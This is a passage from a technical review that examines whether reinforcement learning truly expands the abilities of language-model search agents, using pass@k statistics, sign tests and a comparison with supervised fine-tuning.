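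The remedy treats a token as noise if it is less than 2% as likely as the most likely token, so it wouldn't protect a one-in-a-million token. It could still help a policy reach a very unlikely answer made of moderately unlikely tokens. For example, four tokens with a probability of 3% each have a combined probability below one in a million.

### Search agents

The strongest claim of new ability outside puzzles is about models that use a search tool. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that pass@k is incomplete for such models, because some questions can't be answered in one search no matter how many times the model tries. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model may first have to search for the director's name. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when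 each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model with GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding only correct answers. Half the questions required two searches in sequence, and the other half required a comparison based on two independent searches. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 new questions of each kind, with up to five searches per attempt. They also tested mathematics problems without the search tool.

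| Questions | Base model solved | Policy solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Sequential search | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude from the sequential questions that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges the agent's capability boundary". The result is too small to support that. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time by a two-sided sign test. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier solved 78 questions, only one more than the base model. Adding the comparison questions gives 10 gains and 2 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that training helped within 64 attempts, though it comes from pooling the groups after seeing the results.

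The researchers also calculated confidence intervals by simulating new attempts at each question, using its observed success rate. On the sequential questions, the intervals overlap, at 2 to 8 for gains and 1 to 5 for losses. This method assumes that a question the base model failed 64 times has a success rate of exactly zero, so it can't account for the possibility that the base model failed the five gained questions by chance.

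Even a real gain at 64 attempts would not meet the paper's definition of expanded capability, which requires that the base model fail however many attempts it gets. Sixty-four failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6%. Training used an average of 80 rollouts per question, so at that rate a training question would produce three or four successes.

The policy was less accurate than the base model on the first attempt at sequential questions (33.5% against 36.3%) and moved ahead only after several attempts. Zhai and colleagues interpret the widening gap as new ability. More varied searches could also contribute, since the policy used an average of 45.5 different search sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1 for the base model.

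Their analysis of the policy's behaviour suggests that the strategies were familiar. On the five gained questions, the base model usually found the right first paragraph but used it poorly. The policy started with nearly the same search, then copied the name it needed from that paragraph more directly. In the policy's successful attempts, its search queries had a surprisal of 0.73 nats per token under the base model, and its reasoning had 1.12. The researchers infer from the higher figure that the novelty is in the reasoning. But they don't report these figures for the base model's own successful attempts, and search queries may be easier to predict because they repeat names from the question.

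Zhai and colleagues describe the change as a reweighting of the base model's existing strategies, which they say can help only if the base model already contains useful strategies at a low rate. This describes sharpening well, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the questions were beyond the base model at any sampling budget.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning provides stronger evidence. A model fine-tuned on worked examples for the same 200 questions solved 73 of the sequential questions. The reinforcement-learned policy solved nine that the fine-tuned model missed and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This suggests that training the model on its own attempts preserved its range better than training it to imitate worked examples, but not that its range grew.

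### What the positive cases share

HAS is the best-documented case of a policy mastering a task that its base model failed in every sample. In that experiment and the other promising ones, training rewarded progress before complete solutions became common, either for passing some of the tests, as in the HAS warm-up and the NVIDIA runs, or for solving related puzzles. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used neither, but their larger budgets produced enough complete successes to learn from.

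The policies also practised on many problems that shared a method, so success on one could help with the rest. All the HAS puzzles need a program that tracks a pattern, and the nine rules in the smaller puzzle world all require switching tools after a failure. The runs were long enough to continue through a period when the policies very rarely succeeded. The base models could already produce many parts of a solution, such as the idea of tracking a pattern, and could use either tool.

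None of the experiments tests whether all of these conditions are necessary or shows how rare the HAS solutions were before training. Drawing a million samples from the base model would show whether it produced them at an average rate above a few in a million, and would take about as many rollouts as 1,300 training steps. Scoring the trained policy's programs under the base model would take less compute, and would show whether they are improbable throughout or only at the few points where the base model usually goes wrong.
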